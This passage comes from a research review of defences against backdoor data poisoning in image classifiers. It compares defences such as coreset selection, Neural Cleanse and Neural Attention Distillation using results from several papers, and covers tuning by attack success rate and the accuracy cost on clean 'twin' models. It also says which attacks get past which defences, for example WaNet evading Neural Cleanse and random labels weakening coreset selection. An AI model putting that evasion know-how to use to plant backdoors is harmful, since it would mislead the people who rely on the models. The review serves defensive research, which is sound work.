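The coreset method had the lower ASR and the higher accuracy against every attack, although it used no clean data. For five of the eight attacks, the difference in ASR was less than three points. Most of the gap in average ASR comes from WaNet and Adaptive-Blend. Adaptively Splitting Defence's ASR against WaNet had a standard deviation of 21 points between runs, and Gao and colleagues had measured only 1.7% in their own tests. The Adaptive-Blend result is more reliable, with a standard deviation of seven points.

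Attackers can weaken the coreset method by making poisoned images harder to learn. When Zhao and Wressnegger gave half of the poisoned images random labels instead of the target label, the input-aware attack had an ASR of 30% against the defence, much higher than in the table. But the random labels also lowered the attack's ASR without a defence to 71%. The tests also used at least 1% poison, twenty times as much as Narcissus needs, and a model learns a backdoor more slowly when there is less poison. Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that the method has no theoretical foundation.

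### The assumptions side by side

The table lists the assumption each defence relies on, instead of or in addition to clean data, and an attack that violates that assumption. The ASRs are those Zhao and Wressnegger report for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Assumption about poisoned images | Attack that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | They form a separate minority in feature space | Adaptive-Blend, designed to prevent this |
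| Anti-Backdoor Learning | The model learns them faster than clean images | WaNet (ASR 60%), Adaptive-Blend (62%) |
| Decoupling-Based Defence | Their labels disagree with self-supervised features | Input-aware (99.8%), Low Frequency (96.7%) |
| Adaptively Splitting Defence | The model learns them faster than hard clean images | Adaptive-Blend (35%) |
| Coreset selection | The model stays certain about them throughout training | Input-aware with half the labels random (30%) |

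An attack that breaks a defence on one dataset may fail against it on another. On GTSRB, Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced Adaptive-Blend's ASR to 0.22%, while Decoupling-Based Defence left it at 80%. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was lower with Decoupling-Based Defence. A defender therefore can't safely choose a method based on the attacks it stopped on other datasets.

In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) rely on a different assumption. They observe that small, deliberately harmful changes to an image disturb a backdoored model's answer less when the image is poisoned. They use this to pick out a few clean images, then make the model unlearn them while it relearns the rest. This strengthens the backdoor and makes the model misclassify clean images, which are then easy to identify. Pu and colleagues report an average ASR of almost zero over eight attacks, three of them adaptive. They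 also describe an earlier defence based on the finding that poisoned images are more sensitive than clean ones to transformations. Both findings can hold, because a transformation such as a rotation may damage the trigger while a faint disturbance leaves it intact.

### Can a backdoor be told from a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a defence of this kind has to rest on some assumption. Without any information about the structure of the data or the attack, they claim, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They support this with examples and not with a formal proof. Their reasoning has four steps:

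1. A trigger is a feature, meaning something that an image either has or lacks, like a hat or a pair of ears.
2. Honest datasets also contain features that push a model strongly towards one class.
3. Nobody can describe natural images precisely enough to say which of these features belong in an honest dataset.
4. The same training set could therefore have come from an attacker or from an honest source, and a detector that sees only the training set has to give the same verdict in both cases.

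The first step is little more than a definition, and it covers patches, warps and faint patterns. The second has good evidence behind it. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a prediction of "deer" more likely, although nobody poisoned either dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues also built a natural-looking attack by pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet cats and leaving the labels correct. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever they added a hat to another picture. The pasted hats are only somewhat realistic, but better editing could make them more so.

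The third step is the weakest, because a defender may not need a complete description of natural images, which nobody has. Honest sources rarely label thousands of trucks as cats, and the trucks they do mislabel are unlikely to all carry the same small square. Almost any defender would accept this, but it is still an assumption about the data, so the conclusion stands. This assumption does not help against the hats, where every label is correct and the trigger is an ordinary object. The argument is therefore much stronger for clean-label attacks with natural-looking triggers than for BadNets.

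If the third step holds, the fourth follows, but the fourth concerns only detection. A defender may not need to know whether someone planted the hats, because if a hat makes the model call anything a cat, an attacker can exploit it either way. DP-SGD, for example, limits the influence of any small group of images, regardless of where they came from.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) claims instead that an attacker who trains the model can plant a backdoor that leaves it looking exactly like an honestly trained one. Only someone with a secret key can activate this backdoor, whereas anyone can use a natural feature, such as a tennis ball, as a trigger. The result doesn't apply to a defender who controls the training and distrusts only the data.

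### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is necessary, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that is tied to the attack's success: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on images with a certain feature when exactly *k* other images with that feature were in its training data. A higher output means that the model favours the image's label more clearly. The strength of the feature is

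> *s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

or how much one more such image helps. For a backdoor to work, *g* must rise from a low value to a high one as the attacker adds poison, so the strength must be large somewhere in between.

Khaddaj and colleagues estimated it by training 100,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measuring how each training image affected the predictions for every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another's labels, removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups, and trained a new model. In eight tests with dirty-label and clean-label attacks, accuracy on triggered images rose to between 83% and 85%, from as little as 11% without a defence. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by one to four percentage points.

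In one test the assumption failed at first, because the attacker had poisoned so many images that one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by training on random 30% subsets and removing 20% of the images, but they knew which images were poisoned, and a real defender without that knowledge wouldn't know that the assumption had failed.

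An attacker's trigger also only has to be strong enough to work, even if other features in the data are stronger. Khaddaj and colleagues answer that a stronger natural feature would make a better backdoor, so a defence has no reason to rank the planted one above it. That is a fair point about ranking, but a defender who removes only the natural feature still has a model with a working backdoor.

### Does a clean set escape the argument?

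The argument as stated doesn't apply to a defender with a clean set, because it assumes the defender has only the untrusted data. If hats appear with cats in the untrusted images but not in the trusted ones, the defender has a reason to suspect the hats. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the clean set.

Suppose 25 of the 5,000 cat pictures in the untrusted data, or 0.5%, contain a hat. If hats are naturally that common in cat pictures, a clean set with ten cat pictures has a 95% chance of containing none with a hat. With 250 cat pictures, the number in a clean set of 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, the chance is still 29%. The defender would need about 600 clean cat pictures to bring it below 5%, and as many images of every other class, since any class could be the target. Most clean sets in the literature are smaller than that, so they can't show that a rare feature is unnatural.

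A defence that has a clean set still needs other assumptions. Neural Cleanse uses clean images but misses WaNet because it assumes that the trigger is a patch. Clean images labelled "tennis ball" also contain tennis balls, so comparing the clean set with the poisoned training set would not reveal natural features that an attacker can exploit.

The defender also needs a reason to trust the clean set that doesn't depend on the untrusted data, such as having taken the pictures themselves. If the defender selects the clean set from the poisoned training set by loss, entropy or distance in feature space, the set is only as trustworthy as the assumption behind the selection.

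## Which defences do better against the same attacks?

Papers on backdoor defences use different attacks, networks and settings, so their results are hard to compare. In 2022, Huang and colleagues tested five defences on the same poisoned data. Neural Cleanse and Neural Attention Distillation used a clean set, while DP-SGD, ShrinkPad and Decoupling-Based Defence did not. Abad and colleagues ran a larger comparison for their 2025 survey, mostly with other defences and on harder datasets.

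### The 2022 comparison

Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and on a 30-class subset of ImageNet with 38,939 training images and 1,500 test images. The poisoning rate was 5%, or 2.5% for the label-consistent attack. Each cell in the two tables gives the clean accuracy followed by the attack success rate (ASR), both in per cent.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean set | BadNets | Label-consistent | Blended | WaNet |
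|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 94.92 / 100 | 94.82 / 99.19 | 94.14 / 98.25 | 94.29 / 98.64 |
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | 94.25 / 2.33 | 94.57 / 1.36 | 93.01 / 5.70 | 92.44 / 98.52 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | Yes | 90.47 / 1.20 | 90.98 / 6.54 | 89.72 / 1.51 | 91.83 / 9.49 |
| DP-SGD | No | 44.24 / 14.56 | 69.79 / 9.06 | 53.05 / 20.68 | 52.13 / 39.78 |
| ShrinkPad | No | 90.32 / 10.34 | 90.83 / 13.04 | 79.67 / 55.71 | 74.76 / 85.59 |
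| Decoupling-Based Defence | No | 92.41 / 0.96 | 91.45 / 0.34 | 92.18 / 1.73 | 91.20 / 0.39 |

| ImageNet subset | Clean set | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 80.23 / 90.49 | 82.07 / 95.57 | 80.98 / 96.22 |
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | 80.67 / 32.22 | 82.07 / 27.33 | 80.32 / 99.32 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | Yes | 73.49 / 5.81 | 70.88 / 8.15 | 75.27 / 31.43 |
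| DP-SGD | No | 51.43 / 25.40 | 55.12 / 84.17 | 20.72 / 54.12 |
| ShrinkPad | No | 66.08 / 45.61 | 64.47 / 4.20 | 63.74 / 3.58 |
| Decoupling-Based Defence | No | 80.99 / 0.26 | 81.63 / 0.16 | 82.05 / 0.33 |

Decoupling-Based Defence had the best overall result and used no clean set. Its attack success rate was the lowest in six of the seven cases, and in the seventh it was 0.22 points higher than Neural Attention Distillation's. It lost two to three and a half points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and roughly none on the ImageNet subset, where a one-point difference could be chance because there are only 1,500 test images.

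Huang and colleagues also conclude that the two clean-set defences beat DP-SGD and ShrinkPad, as they expected, because those defences have more information. This is true of Neural Attention Distillation, whose ASR averaged 9% over the seven cases. But Neural Cleanse averaged 38%, slightly worse than DP-SGD (35%) and ShrinkPad (31%), though its accuracy was much higher than theirs. The differences within each group are therefore larger than any difference between the groups.

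### Results that a ranking hides

Neural Cleanse has a poor average mostly because it failed against WaNet, where the ASR was still 98.52% on CIFAR-10 and 99.32% on the ImageNet subset. It searches for a patch, but WaNet warps the image. Without the two WaNet cases, its average ASR would be 14%. It also kept more accuracy on CIFAR-10 than any other defence. A defender who knew that the trigger was a small patch might well choose Neural Cleanse, but if the trigger is something else, the defender can't tell from the high accuracy that the backdoor remains.

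ShrinkPad's results depend even more on the trigger. Against Blended and WaNet on the ImageNet subset, it had a lower ASR than both clean-set defences, but it reduced accuracy by about 17 points. On CIFAR-10, the same two attacks still mostly worked. Huang and colleagues used different triggers on the two datasets, which probably explains much of the difference. Their Blended trigger was a Hello Kitty picture on CIFAR-10 and random noise on ImageNet. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which destroys fine noise but leaves a cartoon recognisable. Likewise, the WaNet warp followed a coarse 4×4 grid on CIFAR-10 but a 224×224 grid on ImageNet, fine enough to move each pixel separately.

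However, this explanation is incomplete. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on VGGFace2, a set of face photographs, using the same attack settings as on ImageNet but a different network, DenseNet-121. With ShrinkPad, the attack success rate was 75.61% for Blended and 30.13% for WaNet. With Neural Attention Distillation, the rates were 10.25% and 4.41%. Decoupling-Based Defence again had the lowest rates, at most 0.17% for each of the three attacks tested.

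DP-SGD looks hopeless in the CIFAR-10 table, with an accuracy of 44.24% under BadNets. Yet Razmi and colleagues lost less than three points of accuracy with it, starting from a pretrained network and facing a fifth as much poison. The amount of poison alone makes a large difference, as Huang and colleagues showed with a milder version of the label-consistent attack:

| Poisoned images | Neural Attention Distillation | DP-SGD |
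|---|---|---|
| 1,250 (2.5%) | 93.04 / 3.95 | 44.28 / 7.97 |
| 300 (0.6%) | 85.14 / 4.39 | 82.25 / 4.30 |

DP-SGD was 49 percentage points less accurate than Neural Attention Distillation, which uses clean data, when 1,250 training images were poisoned, but the two were nearly level when 300 (0.6%) were. DP-SGD needed much less noise to suppress the smaller attack, while Neural Attention Distillation lost more accuracy than it had against the larger one. Comparing them only at 0.6% would have made the clean data look far less valuable.

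### How fair was the comparison?

Huang and colleagues designed the defence that did best of the five, but they took some care to avoid favouring it. They ran it with the same main setting in every case, whereas they tuned DP-SGD and Neural Attention Distillation separately for each attack and reported the best result. They also gave the defences that need clean data an ideal set, a random 5% of the training images, taken before poisoning.

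Huang and colleagues tuned the other defences less. For DP-SGD, they varied only the noise and fixed the clipping limit at 1, though Razmi and colleagues found that the clipping limit and learning rate matter too. Huang and colleagues tested ShrinkPad at only one shrinking rate, 10%, or about three pixels on CIFAR-10. They always added the padding at the bottom right, while the original method places the shrunken image at random. A fixed position moves the trigger by the same amount every time, and by very little if the trigger is near the top-left corner.

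The choice of attacks probably mattered most. Huang and colleagues left out the input-aware attack, published in 2020, because its inventors assumed that the attacker controls training. They adapted and included WaNet, though its inventors had made the same assumption. In other researchers' later tests, Decoupling-Based Defence failed almost completely against the input-aware attack, so including that attack in the 2022 comparison could have changed which defence did best.

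*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), by another team, reports a different ranking. Neural Attention Distillation reduced the ASR of Blended to 0.14%, while Decoupling-Based Defence left it at 99.70%. Against the faint stripes of SIG, the ASRs were 0.48% and 75.57%. Both defences stopped BadNets. Neural Attention Distillation, the clean-set defence, was much more reliable in this comparison, but it lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points. The paper's new method did best, with an ASR of zero for all three attacks.

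### Tuning by ASR is a hidden requirement

Huang and colleagues tuned the two defences by choosing the setting with the largest value of clean accuracy minus ASR. For DP-SGD, the setting was the noise level *σ*. These are some of the results for BadNets on CIFAR-10:

| Noise *σ* | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy minus ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.78 | 100 | −10.22 |
| 0.1 | 69.77 | 100 | −30.23 |
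| 0.3 | 52.48 | 99.99 | −47.51 |
| 0.5 | 44.24 | 14.56 | 29.68 |
| 0.7 | 40.37 | 21.23 | 19.14 |
| 1 | 35.16 | 32.27 | 2.89 |

A real defender sees only the clean accuracy column, which falls steadily as the noise increases and doesn't show that the backdoor stops working between noise levels of 0.3 and 0.5. A defender who chose the most accurate model would use no noise and get an ASR of 100%. Clipping alone had no effect here, although it was enough in Du and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits.

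Measuring ASR requires the real trigger, and a defender who has the trigger doesn't need any of these methods. They could add the trigger to correctly labelled images and retrain the model on them, which *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) describes as the optimal defence. Tuning a defence by ASR therefore assumes knowledge more useful than a clean set. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) makes a similar objection to competitions that use what it calls a "supervised defense", in which teams tune their defences on models they know are poisoned, often by the same kind of attack as in the final test.

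In three cases, Huang and colleagues reported a more accurate model than the one their rule selects. For DP-SGD against BadNets on the ImageNet subset, they reported 51.43% accuracy and an ASR of 25.40%, but a noisier run with 39.33% accuracy and an ASR of 7.49% had a larger difference between the two. For Blended on the same images, the best setting added no noise, so the DP-SGD result comes from clipping alone.

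A defender who doesn't have the trigger can tune Neural Attention Distillation by either of two rules. Its designers' rule is to raise the weight *β* until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. Wu and Wang instead choose settings on a known attack such as BadNets. Huang and colleagues give results for each *β* on the ImageNet subset, so both rules can be tried there. The middle column of this table assumes that the defender accepts losing up to five points of accuracy.

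| Attack | Reported result | Largest *β* within the accuracy limit | *β* that is best for BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 73.49 / 5.81 | 76.88 / 16.99 | 73.49 / 5.81 |
| Blended | 70.88 / 8.15 | 77.57 / 75.79 | 70.88 / 8.15 |
| WaNet | 75.27 / 31.43 | 76.77 / 45.97 | 76.77 / 45.97 |

With the accuracy limit, most of the Blended backdoor survives. On CIFAR-10, the same limit selects the reported settings for these three attacks. Tuning on BadNets does better on the ImageNet subset but can fail elsewhere. On the face photographs, the *β* that was best for BadNets reduced accuracy under WaNet to 20.71%, while another value kept it at 80.69% with an ASR of 4.41%. Tuning on BadNets also takes more resources, because the defender has to train a backdoored model.

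*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark with code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, has the same problem. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) point out in *TARE* that it sets the pruning threshold of Adversarial Neuron Pruning by the attack success rate (ASR) on test images, which they call "an oracle". When they chose the threshold without using ASR, the method lowered the accuracy of a model with almost no poison by 6.44 points instead of 2.49.

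*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tests ways of finding images whose labels an attacker has changed. Comparing detectors at the point where each catches 90% of the poison requires knowing which images are poisoned, but clean images can partly replace that knowledge. A fixed threshold that any defender could use caught 91.3% of the poisoned images when the attacker had relabelled trucks as deer, but only 67.7% when the attacker had relabelled dogs as cats. With 1,000 trusted images, a defender could set the threshold to wrongly flag 5% of clean images, which caught 81.9% of the relabelled dogs. Another rule, based only on the distribution of the detector's scores, caught 95.7% without trusted images, but it deleted 5,917 images, compared with 2,728 for the fixed threshold.

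### The survey's experiments

Abad and colleagues ran every defence without tuning, using the default settings in its published code. They tested three convolutional networks and a vision transformer on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the full ImageNet-1K. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a single pattern computed to mislead a model on any image. They used poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20% and also ran the defences with no poison.

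These experiments did not include DP-SGD, ShrinkPad or Decoupling-Based Defence, and used Neural Cleanse only as a detector. Neural Attention Distillation is therefore the only one of the five defences whose repaired models both studies measured. The table compares it with five other defences. Each figure is an average over networks and attacks, and each range gives the lowest and highest averages across poisoning rates.

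| Defence | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ASR, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, ImageNet-1K | ASR, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Attention Distillation | 61.8–65.1 | 20.5–33.2 | 0.1 | 42.9–50.0 |
| PDB | 60.5–64.8 | 20.7–36.7 | No result | No result |
| Trap and Replace | 48.4–55.2 | 17.5–26.7 | 12.4–14.6 | 1.6–11.7 |
| I-BAU | 38.2–40.2 | 24.6–26.2 | 1.0–2.1 | 0.1–4.4 |
| Spectral Signatures | 46.5–57.9 | 41.4–95.3 | 14.0–16.0 | 83.5–97.7 |
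| META-SIFT | 9.1–12.6 | 8.3–68.3 | 70.8–71.1 | 0.1–1.4 |

Abad and colleagues rank Neural Attention Distillation first on CIFAR-100, but its lead over PDB is very small. PDB plants the defender's own harmless backdoor while the model trains on the untrusted data, so this result gives little reason to prefer repairing a finished model with clean images, as Neural Attention Distillation does.

On ImageNet-1K, Neural Attention Distillation reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. This makes its ASR of around 50% meaningless. A ruined model that gives every image the same label has an ASR of 100% if that label is the target and 0% otherwise, so averaging such runs can produce 50%. The average was 50% even when there was no poison. I-BAU's ASR of 0.1% to 4.4% is misleadingly low, because its accuracy was about 2% or lower.

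META-SIFT, which searches the poisoned training set for a clean subset, was the only defence that kept both high accuracy and a low ASR on ImageNet-1K. Its accuracy of about 71% was close to the average for undefended networks. But on CIFAR-100, where Neural Attention Distillation did best, META-SIFT reduced accuracy to between 9% and 13%. Choosing either method based on its results on one dataset could therefore produce an unusable model on the other.

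A defence's success also depends on the network. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces, left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 and about 51% on the vision transformer. When Abad and colleagues ran one BadNets test ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely between runs for more than half of them. The 2022 tables give one figure per case and no measure of this variation.

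Some of the attacks in the survey were weak even without a defence. WaNet's average ASR on CIFAR-100 was between 34% and 48%, depending on the network, and Blended's was between 37% and 51% on the convolutional networks. Both were above 95% in the 2022 comparison, so a defence that lowers ASR to 25% achieves a much smaller reduction in the survey than it would have in that comparison.

### How the defences handled Narcissus

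Narcissus is the survey's only clean-label attack, and its results are informative only on CIFAR-100, where its ASR without a defence was 84% on ResNet-18, 82% on DenseNet-121, 61% on VGG-19 and 47% on the vision transformer. On MNIST and ImageNet-1K, the ASR without a defence was below 2% for every network, so a low ASR on those datasets doesn't show that a defence works.

The attack on ImageNet-1K may have used too little poison. A clean-label attacker can alter only images of the target class, which make up about 0.1% of a dataset with 1,000 classes. That can't be the whole explanation, since Zeng and colleagues needed to poison only 0.05% of the data on CIFAR-10.

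None of the defences handled Narcissus well on CIFAR-100. META-SIFT and AIBD, another method in the survey, reached a low ASR but reduced accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace was more usable, with an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%. Abad and colleagues report that Neural Attention Distillation and PDB could reduce the ASR of simple triggers to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. Their average ASRs over all attacks were above 20%, so each must have failed badly against at least one other attack.

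Neural Cleanse and two similar detectors, Unicorn and BAN, detected models with working BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed those with Narcissus backdoors. The Narcissus trigger exaggerates features that the target class already has, so a search for a trigger probably finds a similar pattern in a clean model. Clean images don't help much because they contain the same features.

### Does the clean set explain the differences?

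A defence can reach a low ASR and high accuracy without a clean set, as Decoupling-Based Defence did against four attacks. Having a clean set also doesn't guarantee success, since Neural Cleanse failed against WaNet even with one that perfectly matched the training data. Neither study ran the same method with and without a clean set, so it is harder to tell how much having one helps.

Defences with and without a clean set differ in many other ways. Under BadNets on CIFAR-10, Neural Attention Distillation was 46 percentage points more accurate than DP-SGD. Neural Attention Distillation adjusted a trained model that was already 94.92% accurate, whereas DP-SGD trained the whole network with noise at every step. Most of the gap probably comes from that noise. If the lack of clean images were the cause, Decoupling-Based Defence, which also uses no clean images, would have been less accurate too.

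Which kind of defence does better can also depend on the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues tested rates from 0.1% to 10% and found that the ASR after four clean-set defences, including Neural Cleanse and Neural Attention Distillation, typically rose with the rate and then fell sharply. They explain the fall using the label-consistent attack. At a rate of 5%, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed it much more. For most defences that filter the training set, including Decoupling-Based Defence, ASR tended to keep rising with the rate because the filter missed more poisoned images. Two defences may therefore rank differently at 5% and 10%.

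A defence may be unable to work at a given poisoning rate. Huang and colleagues also tested Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-10 and found that BadNets had an ASR of 100% afterwards. They had set the defence to expect at most 500 poisoned images, so it removed only 750 images from the target class, which contained 2,500 poisoned ones. Of those 750, 699 were poisoned, so the method identified poisoned images well, but its limit was too low to remove enough of them. With the correct limit, it would have removed 3,750 images from every class, or three quarters of the training set.

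Neural Attention Distillation kept an accuracy above 70% on 30 ImageNet classes, where Huang and colleagues had tuned *β*, but only 0.1% on all 1,000, where Abad and colleagues had not. Either the larger task or the lack of tuning could explain the difference. The right value of *β* varies widely. A value of 5,000 left an accuracy of 79.98% under BadNets on the ImageNet subset but cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 19.91%. With a different network on the face photographs, a value of 70 was enough to cut it to 47.53%. A default setting could easily ruin a model on a new dataset, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using defaults probably made several defences look worse than they are.

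Whether a defence removes a backdoor can also depend on how the victim trained the model. In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation against BadNets, with the same clean images in both training conditions. The defences removed the backdoor in all 33 runs when the victim had gradually lowered the learning rate during training, but in only 15 of 33 when the victim had kept it constant.

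## What does each defence cost in accuracy and compute?

A defender usually doesn't know whether the training data are poisoned, so they will also run the defence on clean models, where any loss of accuracy brings no benefit. These may be most of the models they handle. Xu and colleagues checked the papers behind five common defences and the BackdoorBench benchmark, and none of the six had measured how a defence affects an unpoisoned model.

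### The never-poisoned twin

*TARE* supplies the missing measurement. For each poisoned model, Xu and colleagues train a never-poisoned twin by the same recipe, with the same random seed but effectively no poison. They then run the identical defence on both models and compare two losses:

> Reported loss = accuracy of the poisoned model before the defence − its accuracy afterwards
>
> Twin's loss = accuracy of the twin before the defence − its accuracy afterwards

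Papers and leaderboards report the first figure. The second is the "tare" of the title, which is the weight of a container that a scale subtracts to give the weight of the contents.

BackdoorBench's software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins contain ten poisoned images out of 50,000. A twin counts as clean only if its attack success rate (ASR) is below 5%. As a check, the team bypassed the restriction and trained some twins with no poisoned images. This changed the losses by at most 0.35 percentage points.

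The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a variant of ResNet-18 and a BadNets attack with a 10% poisoning rate, and was repeated with eleven random seeds. Before any defence, the twins averaged 93.71% accuracy and the poisoned models 91.64%. The table gives the average accuracy losses in percentage points. Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) searches for altered images that fool the model and trains the model to resist them.

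| Defence | Reported loss | Twin's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 9.39 | 33.2 |

The accuracy loss reported for poisoned models is a poor guide to how much accuracy a clean model would lose. Fine-tuning and Neural Attention Distillation lowered the poisoned models' accuracy by one to two points but hardly affected the clean twins. Fine-pruning slightly raised the poisoned models' accuracy but lowered the twins' by a point. I-BAU lowered the twins' accuracy more than the poisoned models', mainly because the twins started higher and both ended at about 88%.

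Some of these averages are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Adversarial Neuron Pruning's average accuracy loss runs from 0.4 to 4.6 points. Even that range is too favourable, because the loss rises to 6.44 points when the pruning threshold isn't chosen by attack success rate.

Xu and colleagues report the two losses side by side and don't subtract the twin's loss from the reported loss, because the difference doesn't reliably measure the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. Averaged over the seven defences other than Anti-Backdoor Learning, the difference is 0.36 of 2.34 points, or 15%. But the poisoned models also started two points lower, and a low start can change the result by itself. Xu and colleagues tested this by making clean models less accurate, either by giving some training images wrong labels or by leaving out part of the training data. Correcting for the low start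 raised the 15% to 64% using the models with wrong labels, and lowered it to −3% using the models with less data.

### Why unlearning harms a clean model

Anti-Backdoor Learning unlearns the 1% of training images with the lowest loss, even when the dataset is clean. In that case, the images share no trigger for the model to forget. They are probably among the most typical images of their classes, so a model that learns to misclassify them will also misclassify many similar ones.

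All eleven BadNets twins lost more than 20 points of accuracy, as did 41 of the 50 twins that Xu and colleagues trained for seven different attacks. They record this as a failure and leave it out of their averages. D-BR, another defence that unlearns suspicious images, caused the same loss in 35 of 50 twins. A defender with some trusted test images would notice such a failure and could retrain the model in the ordinary way.

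I-BAU and SAU also always find something to unlearn. Both search for changes to an image that make the model fail, and such changes exist for every ordinary image classifier, with or without a backdoor. In one comparison, SAU lowered the twins' accuracy by 2.88 points, while plain fine-tuning at SAU's learning rate lowered it by only 0.45. Most of the difference comes from the unlearning itself.

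Other poisoned-set-only defences should reduce accuracy on clean data less. Decoupling-Based Defence removes the labels of half the training set and coreset selection leaves out nearly half the images, but neither trains the model to give wrong answers. Their accuracy losses on poisoned data, at most a few points on CIFAR-10, may therefore be a fair estimate of their losses on clean data. *TARE* does not test this with twins, since Anti-Backdoor Learning is the only one of its eight defences that uses no clean set.

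### A repair that depends on an alarm

Neural Cleanse avoids this problem in principle, because it repairs a model only if its detector finds an abnormally small trigger. The detector raised false alarms on 5 of the 11 BadNets twins. Repairing those five lowered their accuracy by an average of 2.71 percentage points, while the other six lost no accuracy.

Repairing a model after a false alarm lowers its accuracy more than repairing one with a real trigger. Xu and colleagues showed this with their own implementation of Neural Cleanse on 14 pairs of models, each with one poisoned and one clean model. The detector flagged all 14 poisoned models and identified the right target class each time, and the repair lowered their accuracy by only 0.78 points. It also flagged four of the clean models, which lost 2.8 to 3.7 points each. When the team repaired every clean model, regardless of whether it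 had been flagged, the average loss was 3.40 points.

In a poisoned model, the search recovers a small patch, which the model can learn to ignore with little loss of accuracy. In a clean model, the search constructs a large, diffuse pattern that overlaps with features the model relies on. Results from the twins suggest that a false alarm can reduce accuracy by several times the loss of under 1% that Wang and colleagues considered minor.

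The expected accuracy loss on a clean model is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the drop in accuracy from a needless repair. With 4 false alarms in 14 and a drop of 3.40 points, that is about one point. A stricter detector would reduce this loss but miss more backdoors, and BackdoorBench's version already missed three of the eleven poisoned BadNets models.

### The expected loss

Suppose a defender thinks that a model has a backdoor with probability *p*. The average accuracy they should expect to lose is

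> Expected loss = (1 − *p*) × twin's loss + *p* × reported loss

For Neural Attention Distillation with *p* = 0.1, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 2.10 = 0.51 points, or about 51 more errors in every 10,000 predictions. Papers report only the loss for *p* = 1, which is 2.10 points here. The table applies the formula to the BadNets results.

| Defence | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 |
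|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 1.01 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 0.35 | 0.51 | 1.22 | 2.10 |
| Fine-pruning | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0.42 | −0.22 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.53 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 2.53 | 2.89 | 4.50 | 6.50 |
| SAU | 2.69 | 2.57 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| I-BAU | 5.68 | 5.52 | 4.78 | 3.85 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 33.0 | 30.8 | 21.3 | 9.39 |

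The best choice can depend on *p*. Fine-pruning is a better choice than Neural Attention Distillation when a backdoor is likely, but a worse one when *p* is below 0.24. SAU is better than Neural Attention Distillation only when *p* is above 0.77. Xu and colleagues found four statistically reliable reversals of this kind on BadNets but none on WaNet or Blended, so the exact thresholds shouldn't be trusted for other attacks.

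The formula also counts only accuracy, so doing nothing has an expected loss of zero even though it leaves every backdoor in place. A defender has to weigh the loss of half a point of accuracy against the harm a working backdoor would do and the chance that the defence fails to remove it.

A defender can measure a particular model's accuracy on trusted images before and after a defence, without needing a twin. Twins help with choosing a defence in advance. A company that has a clean model of the same design, such as an earlier release, can use it as a substitute for a twin. The substitute's average error was 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, fine-pruning, Neural Attention Distillation and SAU, and 1.6 to 6.8 points for the other four defences, because their results vary so much between runs.

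### Accuracy gains from a training error

On BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, some defences appear to raise a model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains to an error in how the benchmark trains the poisoned models.

Training usually starts with a high learning rate and lowers it later, which lets the model settle on more precise weights. BackdoorBench trains for 100 passes over the data and gradually lowers the rate for most attacks. For WaNet, the input-aware attack and BPP, which reduces the number of colours in an image, it schedules the first drop after pass 100, so the rate never falls and the models end up less accurate than they should be. BackdoorBench kept this schedule from the attacks' inventors, who trained for 600 to 1,000 passes.

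Fine-tuning then makes up for the poor training. To check whether the schedule was responsible, the team swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table shows the results for the models trained with swapped schedules, where a negative loss means that accuracy rose.

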